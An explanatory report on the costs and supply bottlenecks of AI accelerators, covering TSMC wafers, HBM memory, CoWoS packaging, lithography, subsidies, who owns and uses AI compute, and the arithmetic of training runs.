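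The Poisson formula tends to be too pessimistic for large dies. Defects often cluster, so several may land on one die and leave its neighbours intact. Chip designers also plan for defects. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, but the standard server version uses only 132, so Nvidia can salvage a die with a few faulty blocks by switching them off. Epoch AI puts the yield of Blackwell's dies, which are almost as large, at between 40 and 70 percent, with 60 percent most likely. Without salvage or clustering, a yield of 60 percent would require a defect density of about 0.064.

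### From the die to the accelerator

Among recent accelerators, Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has the best public cost estimate. It contains two dies of about 800 mm² each. A $17,000 wafer holds about 64 such dies, of which about 38 are usable at a 60 percent yield, so each usable die costs Nvidia about $450 and the pair about $900.

That is a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the HBM at $2,900 and the packaging at $1,100. The remaining $1,500 or so covers the circuit board, power parts, testing, and the dies and memory lost when packaging fails, since good parts can't be removed from a failed package. If a fifth of packages failed, near the middle of Epoch AI's range, the losses would come to about $950 per working accelerator.

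Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell accelerator. At $35,000 the money divides like this:

| Part of the price | Amount | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | 3% |
| HBM | $2,900 | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Packaging losses, other parts, testing | $1,500 | 4% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | 82% |

An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James also estimated the cost at about $6,000, Tom's Hardware reports. The margin is less certain than the cost, because Nvidia sells most Blackwells inside larger systems, probably at lower margins, and big customers negotiate. The margin also has to pay for design. Huang puts the development cost of Nvidia's recent chip designs at over $10 billion, or over $2,000 per accelerator if the company sells five million.

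Memory is the cost most likely to have changed. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $15 per gigabyte for the B200's 192 GB. If that price doubled, the accelerator would cost about $10,000 to make, including the memory lost in failed packages, and the margin at a selling price of $35,000 would still be about 71 percent. Newer models also carry more memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13 to 14 percent.

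TSMC's wafer prices therefore have little effect on what an AI developer pays. A 10 percent increase would add about $90 to the cost of a B200. Nvidia's margin matters far more, so companies have good reason to avoid it if they can. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Broadcom handles their production. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that the seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. The paper also quotes an estimate that Amazon's Trainium2, a weaker chip, costs Amazon only about $4,000.

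A chip's price equals its cost divided by one minus the seller's gross margin. At Broadcom's estimated margin of 60 percent, a TPU that costs $5,000 sells for $5,000 / 0.4, or $12,500.

People often confuse cost and price, partly because each seller's price is the next buyer's cost. The $900 that Nvidia pays for a pair of dies includes TSMC's profit, and TSMC may spend only about $300 to make them. Confusing the two can lead to badly wrong chip counts. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 accelerators after the United States restricted their sale to China in April 2025. Companies record inventory at cost, so Epoch AI divided the write-off by the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with independent reports. Dividing it by a selling price of, say, $12,000 would have given about 160,000.

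### What TSMC is spending, and when the wafers arrive

In January 2026 TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. In July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes and 10 to 20 percent for packaging, testing and masks. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the increase mainly to growing demand but also to rising tool prices, so some of the extra money will not add capacity.

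TSMC confirmed its spending range in October. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. To reach the range, it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third. Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion.

Wei said in October that TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction, a figure 郑 (2026) also reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC usually builds four or five at a time. It plans 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, including some for packaging.

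Few of these will make wafers soon. TSMC expects a new 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to start volume production in the first half of 2027, and another there a year later. A 3 nm fab in Japan should follow in 2028. The second Arizona fab shows how long the wait can be. In December 2022, *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) described a $40 billion plan that already included it. The building is now complete and workers are installing the machines, but volume production won't begin until the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years later.

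For this reason, announced investment is a poor measure of capacity. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona. That would pay for capacity of about 470,000 wafers a month at IBS's price for a 2 nm fab, or about 320,000 at the illustrative fab's price. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC made about 325,000 wafers a month at 3 and 5 nm in late 2025, so the investment appears large enough to match or exceed its entire leading-edge output. But the sum also covers packaging plants, and Wei told analysts in July that he had no firm schedule for the newest $100 billion and that the timing would depend on the market.

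A forecast of compute for the next two years should count only fabs that are already installing machines and have a date for volume production.

### Arizona and Taiwan

AMD has said that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost 5 to 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan, TrendForce reports. Some people in the industry put the difference at 30 percent for 4 nm chips. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in later years as more American fabs start up. At TSMC's third-quarter revenue, a 2-point drop would reduce gross profit by about $930 million a quarter.

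The McKinsey Global Institute's 28 nm model helps explain why wafers cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan. Labour is less than a tenth of the cost of a wafer in Taiwan but accounts for about half of the difference, mostly because American wages are higher. Construction costs at least twice as much in the United States and accounts for another 30 to 40 percent. American fabs also take at least 24 months from the start of construction to first production, compared with 12 to 16 in Taiwan. Cheaper American electricity narrows the gap a little.

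Machines and materials cost about the same everywhere. They make up more of the total cost at the leading edge, so the percentage cost gap between locations should be smaller there than at 28 nm. In the illustrative fab, doubling the cost of a $6.25 billion building and spreading the extra over 20 years would add about $870 to each wafer, or 3 percent of a $30,000 price.

The price gap between Arizona and Taiwan hardly matters for AI accelerators. A premium of 5 to 20 percent on the dies adds $45 to $180 to a B200, and even 30 percent adds only $270, less than 1 percent of the selling price. Nvidia could easily pay that for a supply outside Taiwan, so wafer prices don't limit Arizona's share.

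### What subsidies change

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for chip research and manufacturing and a 25 percent tax credit on investment in fabs, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. TSMC's grant under the Act was $6.6 billion, or 2.5 percent of what the company has now promised to invest in Arizona. The tax credit is worth much more because it grows with the investment.

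If the whole cost of the illustrative fab qualified, the credit would change its capital cost per wafer as follows:

| | Full use | 70% use |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | $13,900 | $19,800 |
| 25% credit | $10,400 | $14,900 |
| 35% credit | $9,000 | $12,900 |

A 25 percent credit offsets only a fall in utilisation from 100 to 75 percent, so a subsidised fab with too few orders can still have higher costs than a full unsubsidised one. Governments can fund a building and its machines much more easily than they can supply customers, so McKinsey recommends pairing subsidies with long-term purchase commitments.

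Larger subsidies can close the regional cost gap at older nodes. Germany is covering about half of the announced investment in a new TSMC joint venture in Dresden. In McKinsey's model, support on that scale cuts the cost of a 28 nm wafer from about $4,000 to $3,000, near the cost in Taiwan. Taiwan and South Korea also subsidise their chipmakers through tax credits, so part of an American or German subsidy only offsets what rivals already receive.

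China's main instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The government has raised money for it three times since 2014, most recently 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The fund mostly buys shares in chip companies. A state investor can wait longer for a return or do without one, although its shareholding doesn't make a fab cheaper to build. In the illustrative fab, the capital cost per wafer is $13,900 if the owner only wants its money back and $18,300 if investors want 10 percent a year. The $4,400 difference is more than a 25 percent tax credit would save at full use.

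Chinese chipmakers also receive tax rebates, cheap loans and cheap land, and customers who buy Chinese chips can get up to half their electricity costs back. McKinsey reports that chips at nodes between 22 and 65 nm sell for 25 to 30 percent less in mainland China than identical chips elsewhere, which it attributes to subsidised expansion and fierce competition. A low Chinese price is therefore weak evidence of a low production cost. Subsidies can pay for more DUV machines, and for the extra processing steps and discarded dies that come with using them at 7 nm, but they can't buy the EUV machines that export controls keep out of China.

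## Finding the part that limits output: machines, memory or packaging

Each accelerator needs logic dies, HBM stacks and a place on a packaging line, and extra supplies of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The number of accelerators made in a month is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

accelerators = min(good logic dies / dies per package, HBM stacks / stacks per package, packages the lines can assemble)

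Suppose every accelerator uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. In one month, the fabs deliver 900,000 good dies, memory makers deliver 3.2 million stacks, and the packaging lines process 20,000 wafers with 15 packages on each.

| | Logic is enough for | HBM is enough for | Packaging is enough for | Accelerators made | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 450,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | Packaging |
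| Packaging doubles | 450,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | HBM |
| HBM doubles too | 450,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 | Logic |

Doubling packaging capacity raises output by only a third, because HBM supply then becomes the limit. Doubling HBM supply first would not change output.

Designers can also put less memory in each accelerator. With six stacks per accelerator instead of eight, 3.2 million stacks would be enough for about 530,000 accelerators. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of next year's flagship because memory is expensive and scarce.

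Chipmaking machines don't appear in the formula, but they help determine how fast the supply of dies and memory can grow.

### Lithography

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 of them a second. A first pulse flattens each droplet and a second turns it into plasma, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses, and even the mask is a mirror. Each mirror loses about 30 percent of the light, so after ten reflections less than 3 percent is left. The machine prints a field of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so a single die can't be much larger than 850 mm².

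The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

half-pitch ≈ 0.3 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of about 43 nm. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm. The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, have an aperture of 0.55 and reach about 7 nm.

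ASML is the only maker of EUV machines because the technology took about two decades to develop and ASML's competitors, Nikon and Canon of Japan, gave up on it. ASML drew on research from American national laboratories, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company in 2012 and paid for part of the work. ASML also depends on single suppliers, including two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the laser. A new competitor would have to reproduce this network of research, funding and suppliers.

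ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 for about €8.3 billion and 48 in 2025 for about €11.6 billion, so the average price rose from about €190 million to €240 million. As a rough estimate, if a machine exposes 100 wafers an hour, allowing for downtime, it makes 876,000 exposures a year. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, so one machine can support about 3,650 wafers a month, and a fab that makes 50,000 a month needs about 14 machines. The 48 machines sold in 2025 could support about 175,000 wafers a month, a little over half of what TSMC made at 3 and 5 nm in late 2025. But TSMC gets only some of the machines, because Samsung, Intel and the memory makers buy them too.

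TSMC told analysts in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. In October it described the supply of equipment as tight, but said it plans with toolmakers well in advance, according to 张. A shortage of finished buildings may be the more immediate constraint. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that TSMC and the memory makers lack cleanroom space for new machines. TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm production.

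Chinese fabs can't buy EUV machines, so they print fine patterns with DUV machines by multi-patterning. The fab prints every second line, etches the pattern, then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. Finer patterns need three or four passes, each aligned with the last to within a few nanometres. The best DUV machines cost about a third as much as EUV machines and work faster, so the exposures themselves are affordable. The extra etching, deposition and inspection cost more, and so do the defects. Suppose a fab replaces ten EUV layers with DUV layers that need three passes each. If each of the 20 extra passes ruins 1 percent of the dies, 82 percent survive (0.99²⁰), and a yield of 60 percent falls to 49 percent.

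### Other tools and design software

Lithography is the most concentrated part of the equipment market, but several other steps depend on one or two companies.

| Step | Leading suppliers | How replaceable they are |
|---|---|---|
| DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Nikon is an alternative for some of the finer layers |
| Coating and developing resist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Very hard to replace on EUV lines |
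| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron | Two or three suppliers for most steps |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US), Lasertec (Japan) for EUV masks | Hard, especially at the leading edge |
| Thinning and cutting wafers | Disco (Japan) | Hard for thin memory dies |
| Testing | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | Each can partly replace the other |

A second supplier is of limited use in an emergency because engineers tune hundreds of process steps to particular machines, and replacing a machine means months of test wafers. Fabs also rely on toolmakers for parts and repairs, so a machine can stop working long before it wears out if the supplier withdraws its engineers. China's makers of etching and deposition tools have progressed much further than its lithography companies.

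Chip design depends on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The first two are American, and Siemens bases its design-software business in the United States. The programs turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors, and check that layout against the foundry's rules. For each new process, the software companies have to get their tools certified with the foundry. In September 2026, I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, carried announcements of such work with TSMC by Cadence and Siemens. A newcomer can't get even good tools certified without access to the leading foundries' confidential process data. Chinese companies sell competing tools, but these are weakest for the most advanced processes.

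Losing this software wouldn't reduce this month's output, because the masks for current chips already exist. It would delay the next designs.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM consists of stacked dies of ordinary memory circuits (DRAM). The maker etches tiny vertical holes through each die, fills them with metal, grinds the die thin and bonds eight or twelve dies together. A base die at the bottom connects the stack to the processor. The current generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack. At 11 gigabits a second per connection, a stack delivers 2.8 terabytes a second, and eight stacks deliver 22.5. This is close to the 22 terabytes a second that Epoch AI gives for Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator.

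Stacking makes high yields harder to reach. If each of twelve dies has a 99 percent chance of surviving the process, 89 percent of stacks work, but at 98 percent only 78 percent do. Speed is also difficult. In March, Chiam and colleagues judged that Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung in reaching Nvidia's speed target for HBM4. These three companies control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

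HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect close to four times with HBM4. So when memory makers moved wafers to HBM, they gave up three or four bits of ordinary memory for every bit of HBM they added. AI Frontiers reports that DRAM costs rose by an estimated 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, largely for this reason.

The price rise then made HBM less attractive to produce. If HBM4 takes four times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for four times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for more than that to cover the extra cost of stacking. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, relays a Korean newspaper's report that a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack could go from $600 to $1,300 in 2027, or from about $17 to $36 per gigabyte. At $17, a maker would earn more from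 ordinary DRAM once it sold for over about $4 a gigabyte. At $36, that threshold would be about $9. Li (2026), in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, describes how high prices for DDR5, the standard memory in new servers and PCs, gave SK Hynix leverage in negotiating HBM4 prices.

Hart's report is second-hand, but SK Hynix has since confirmed the direction of the price change. In October its finance chief said the company had agreed 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers, and that the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow significantly (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). At Hart's prices, the memory for an accelerator with eight stacks would cost $10,400, up from $4,800.

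SK Hynix's third-quarter results show how severe the shortage has become. Revenue was 104.6 trillion won ($78.1 billion). Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, reports that revenue rose 328 percent from a year earlier and that the operating margin was 80 percent. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 percent in the same quarter.

Buyers are now reserving memory years ahead. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that agreements across the industry run for three to five years. Some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026).

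SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company is negotiating long contracts, so it benefits when buyers believe this, and investors seem less sure. Its shares have lost about half their value since their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending will slow. Supply is also growing. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won this year, up from about 30 trillion, and expects a new plant in Cheongju to reach full capacity by the end of December.

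### Packaging

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC bonds logic dies and HBM stacks to a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer into separate packages and mounts each one on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. In the older version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is one piece of silicon. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges sit inside a cheaper material and carry signals between neighbouring dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses prices of $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer.

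Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports a much higher packaging yield than Epoch AI had estimated for Blackwell. If Blackwell's yield is as high, the dies and memory lost in failed packages cost less than $100 per accelerator, compared with $950 when a fifth of packages fail.

Capacity has grown about ninefold in three years:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
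|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 130,000 (estimate) |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (market reports) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (plan) |

The figures up to 2025 are from Epoch AI. The 2027 figure is from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and the others are from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI used an earlier range of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026, so either TSMC has expanded faster than analysts expected or the estimates are imprecise.

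Growth in wafers per month overstates growth in packages, because the packages are getting larger. Epoch AI gives TSMC's maximum package size as 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. A 300 mm wafer has about 83 times the area of such a die, so it fits at most 15 packages of the 2026 size, 8 of the 2027 size or 5 of the 2028 size, and fewer after waste at the edges. If every customer used the maximum size, 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 would carry up to 1.95 million packages, while 260,000 a month in 2028 would carry up to 1.3 million, though each of those would hold far more compute. To contain the cost, TSMC is developing a version of this packaging that uses panels instead of round wafers.

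Nvidia has by far the largest booking, at about 650,000 wafers for 2026, or roughly half of the year's output, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia used 377,000 wafers (59 percent), Google 81,000 (13 percent) and AMD 55,000 (9 percent). Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027.

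Customers who can't get enough CoWoS have other options. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States already do some of this work, and Intel sells a competing method called EMIB, which Google and Amazon are adopting to varying degrees. TSMC's management told analysts in July that packaging was still in short supply and that competitors' packaging helped its wafer business, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That makes sense if packaging limits output, because every package Intel assembles may need TSMC dies.

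### What limits output in late 2026

The limit has moved before. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each component went to the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon):

| | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

Packaging was the limit at the start of this period and HBM was by the end. The same four companies took only about 12 percent of leading-edge logic in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. (The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones, and the one for HBM in Q4 2025 depends heavily on how Epoch AI dated Nvidia's inventory.)

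Logic supply has become much tighter since then, because the main accelerator families are all moving to TSMC's 3 nm process. In March, Chiam and colleagues called 3 nm wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, with memory next and packaging easing. They expected AI chips, including processors and networking, to take just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. SemiAnalysis later wrote that attention was shifting from CoWoS to memory, according to PulseAugur's *AI hardware bottleneck shifts to memory, consuming most advanced wafers*. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also describes packaging as loosening in the first half of the year.

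The packaging shortage may not have eased for TSMC's customers. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS were all in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

A packaging line can be full without limiting output, though, and Nvidia's figures suggest that something else is limiting its production. In 2025 the company sold about 4.5 million accelerators and used 377,000 CoWoS wafers, or about 12 accelerators per wafer. At that ratio, its 650,000 wafers for 2026 would be enough for 7.8 million accelerators, but Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's share of the HBM supply that it will produce 5.9 million. The comparison is rough, because some of the wafers will go into accelerators sold in 2027 and Rubin's package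 may reduce the number per wafer. A reduction of about a quarter would close the gap.

Prices also suggest that memory is what limits output. The price of HBM4 may more than double in 2027, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a much smaller rise for packaging. But TSMC tends to ration its capacity instead of charging as much as customers would pay, so its prices probably understate how scarce its wafers and packaging are.

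The best reason to rank memory above logic as the limit on output is how much supply each could take from other products. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones to AI would provide dies for about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, 12 percent of Nvidia's estimated output. Those accelerators would need 5.6 million more HBM stacks. A 25 percent fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80 percent of this year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times the wafer area for the same capacity, so those wafers would meet only 20 to 27 percent of that demand, and only if memory makers had enough equipment to stack it.

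HBM is therefore the most likely limit on world output in late 2026, with 3 nm logic close behind and packaging third. Logic could become the main limit in 2027 if new HBM plants start on time. Individual companies can face different limits. For example, a small designer with no CoWoS booking is short of packaging regardless of total world capacity.

### How to tell if this is wrong

A mistaken answer should show up in what accumulates and what stands idle.

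| Actual limit | What accumulates | What has spare capacity | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Unpackaged logic dies | Packaging lines | Memory contracts rise |
| Packaging | Logic dies and HBM stacks | Little at first, then memory plants and fabs | Packaging prices rise and work moves to Amkor or Intel |
| Logic | HBM stacks | Packaging lines | Wafer prices rise and memory contracts weaken |
| Data centres or power | Finished accelerators | Eventually every earlier step | Accelerator prices fall |

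Packaging lines can sit idle for lack of either memory or logic. Inventories can show which is short, because companies report them by stage of production. In January 2026 Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up much of the raw materials attributable to AI chips, and that logic dies waiting for packaging count as unfinished products. If raw materials grew faster than sales while unfinished products didn't, HBM would probably no longer be the limit.

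Total stocks can hide a shortage of one variety. In mid-2025, stocks of CoWoS-S built up while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight. Inventories can also rise because a company is preparing for a new product or because export rules have blocked a sale. At the end of 2025, Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock, probably for Chinese customers.

Memory contract prices would be a late sign that the shortage had ended. SK Hynix's agreements include deposits and other guarantees that the customer will buy, so these prices could stay high after demand had fallen. The spot price of ordinary DRAM, which traders set daily, would probably fall first.

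## Working out who can train a frontier model

Anyone who wants to train a frontier model needs money, an allocation of chips and enough electricity to run them. How much of each they need depends on how many operations the training run takes. Because HBM and 3 nm wafers are both in short supply, a buyer who spends an extra billion dollars in late 2026 mostly gets accelerators that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

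### Getting an allocation

*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028. They had also booked all of its planned fourth Arizona fab before construction began. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. It also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less, because it worries that AI demand could disappear. Memory makers want deposits and multi-year contracts. All of this favours companies that can commit billions of dollars long before they receive any chips.

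Nvidia then divides its output among its own customers. It doesn't publish how it decides, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13 percent, Amazon and Google for about 9 percent each and Oracle for 7 to 8 percent. These five also pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than smaller cloud companies. Another 15 percent of the revenue came from what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects promoted by governments outside the United States and mostly owned by companies.

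Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips let the two companies avoid waiting for Nvidia's chips, but they still need TSMC's wafers and the same scarce HBM. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million because Google couldn't get enough CoWoS packaging. Output has still grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and equal to 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on the rated speed of one Nvidia H100.

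OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute under long contracts. OpenAI's main suppliers have been Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies specialising in AI. Anthropic's have been Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic also agreed this year to rent the Colossus 1 data centre from a direct competitor, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, and Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 an hour per H100e. Epoch AI assumed $2 an hour for an H100 when it modelled CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Because the sum also covers part of Colossus 2, the actual premium is smaller than these figures suggest, but it's probably still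 large.

The shortage has also affected smaller customers. Rental prices normally fall as better chips arrive, but CNAS finds that an H100 costs more to rent in 2026 than it did several years ago. Epoch AI estimates that hourly rental prices had risen about 30 percent this year by May.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts Google alone at about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, with almost 4 million of that in TPUs.

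Nobody publishes a register of chips, so these figures come from a chain of inferences. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among owners. Microsoft is a good example. Analysts put it at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88 percent of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was about 21 percent. A discount of 10 percent would mean that Microsoft got more chips for its money than the average customer. With h as the hyperscalers' share of the market and d as their discount, the adjustment is

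(1 − h × d) / (1 − d) = (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06

which raises Microsoft's share of the chips to about 22 percent. Epoch AI then checks the answer against capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 because the original figure implied that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending had fallen during an AI boom.

The method covers only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei), and it counts chips as owned when the seller records the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are bought, about 16 million were running by then, and if the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were. The H100e unit also compares chips by their peak rate on 8-bit numbers, so it ignores differences in memory, networking and software. These problems affect the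 total more than the five companies' share of it, so the 71 percent figure is fairly safe as a rough guide.

The 71 percent covers chips owned by the five American owners, wherever those chips are. It is different from the 72 percent of compute added since 2022 that has ended up in the United States, whoever owns it. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia counts only towards the 71 percent, and a CoreWeave data centre in Texas counts only towards the 72 percent. Epoch AI bases the geographical estimate on customs records and domestic production. Countries other than the United States and China got only about 18 percent of the added compute.

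The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and later evidence is mixed. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Google's TPU output has since jumped, but Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs this year, so Google won't own all of them. The total has certainly grown. Epoch AI reported in October that the compute sold each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. At 2.5 times that rate, they would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to roughly 53 million.

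Ownership also differs from use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100e used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
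| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest did work such as choosing what people see on Instagram, running smaller companies' models and generating images. A frontier lab can therefore still grow by outbidding other users, but the amount of compute it can gain this way is limited. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, which would give them two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five.

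### The training formula

The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

The peak rate is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never waited. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, it is about 989 trillion. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high, but it applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern, which is rare in training. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful training work. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from one another, and when hardware fails.

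Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

At 30 percent utilisation, the same cluster would perform only 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak rate, so the total could reach 6.2 × 10²⁶ if utilisation didn't fall.

Developers can partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. A developer with 25,000 H100s could reach the same total in 360 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a model that takes a year to train comes out with year-old methods, and competitors will have moved on to better chips.

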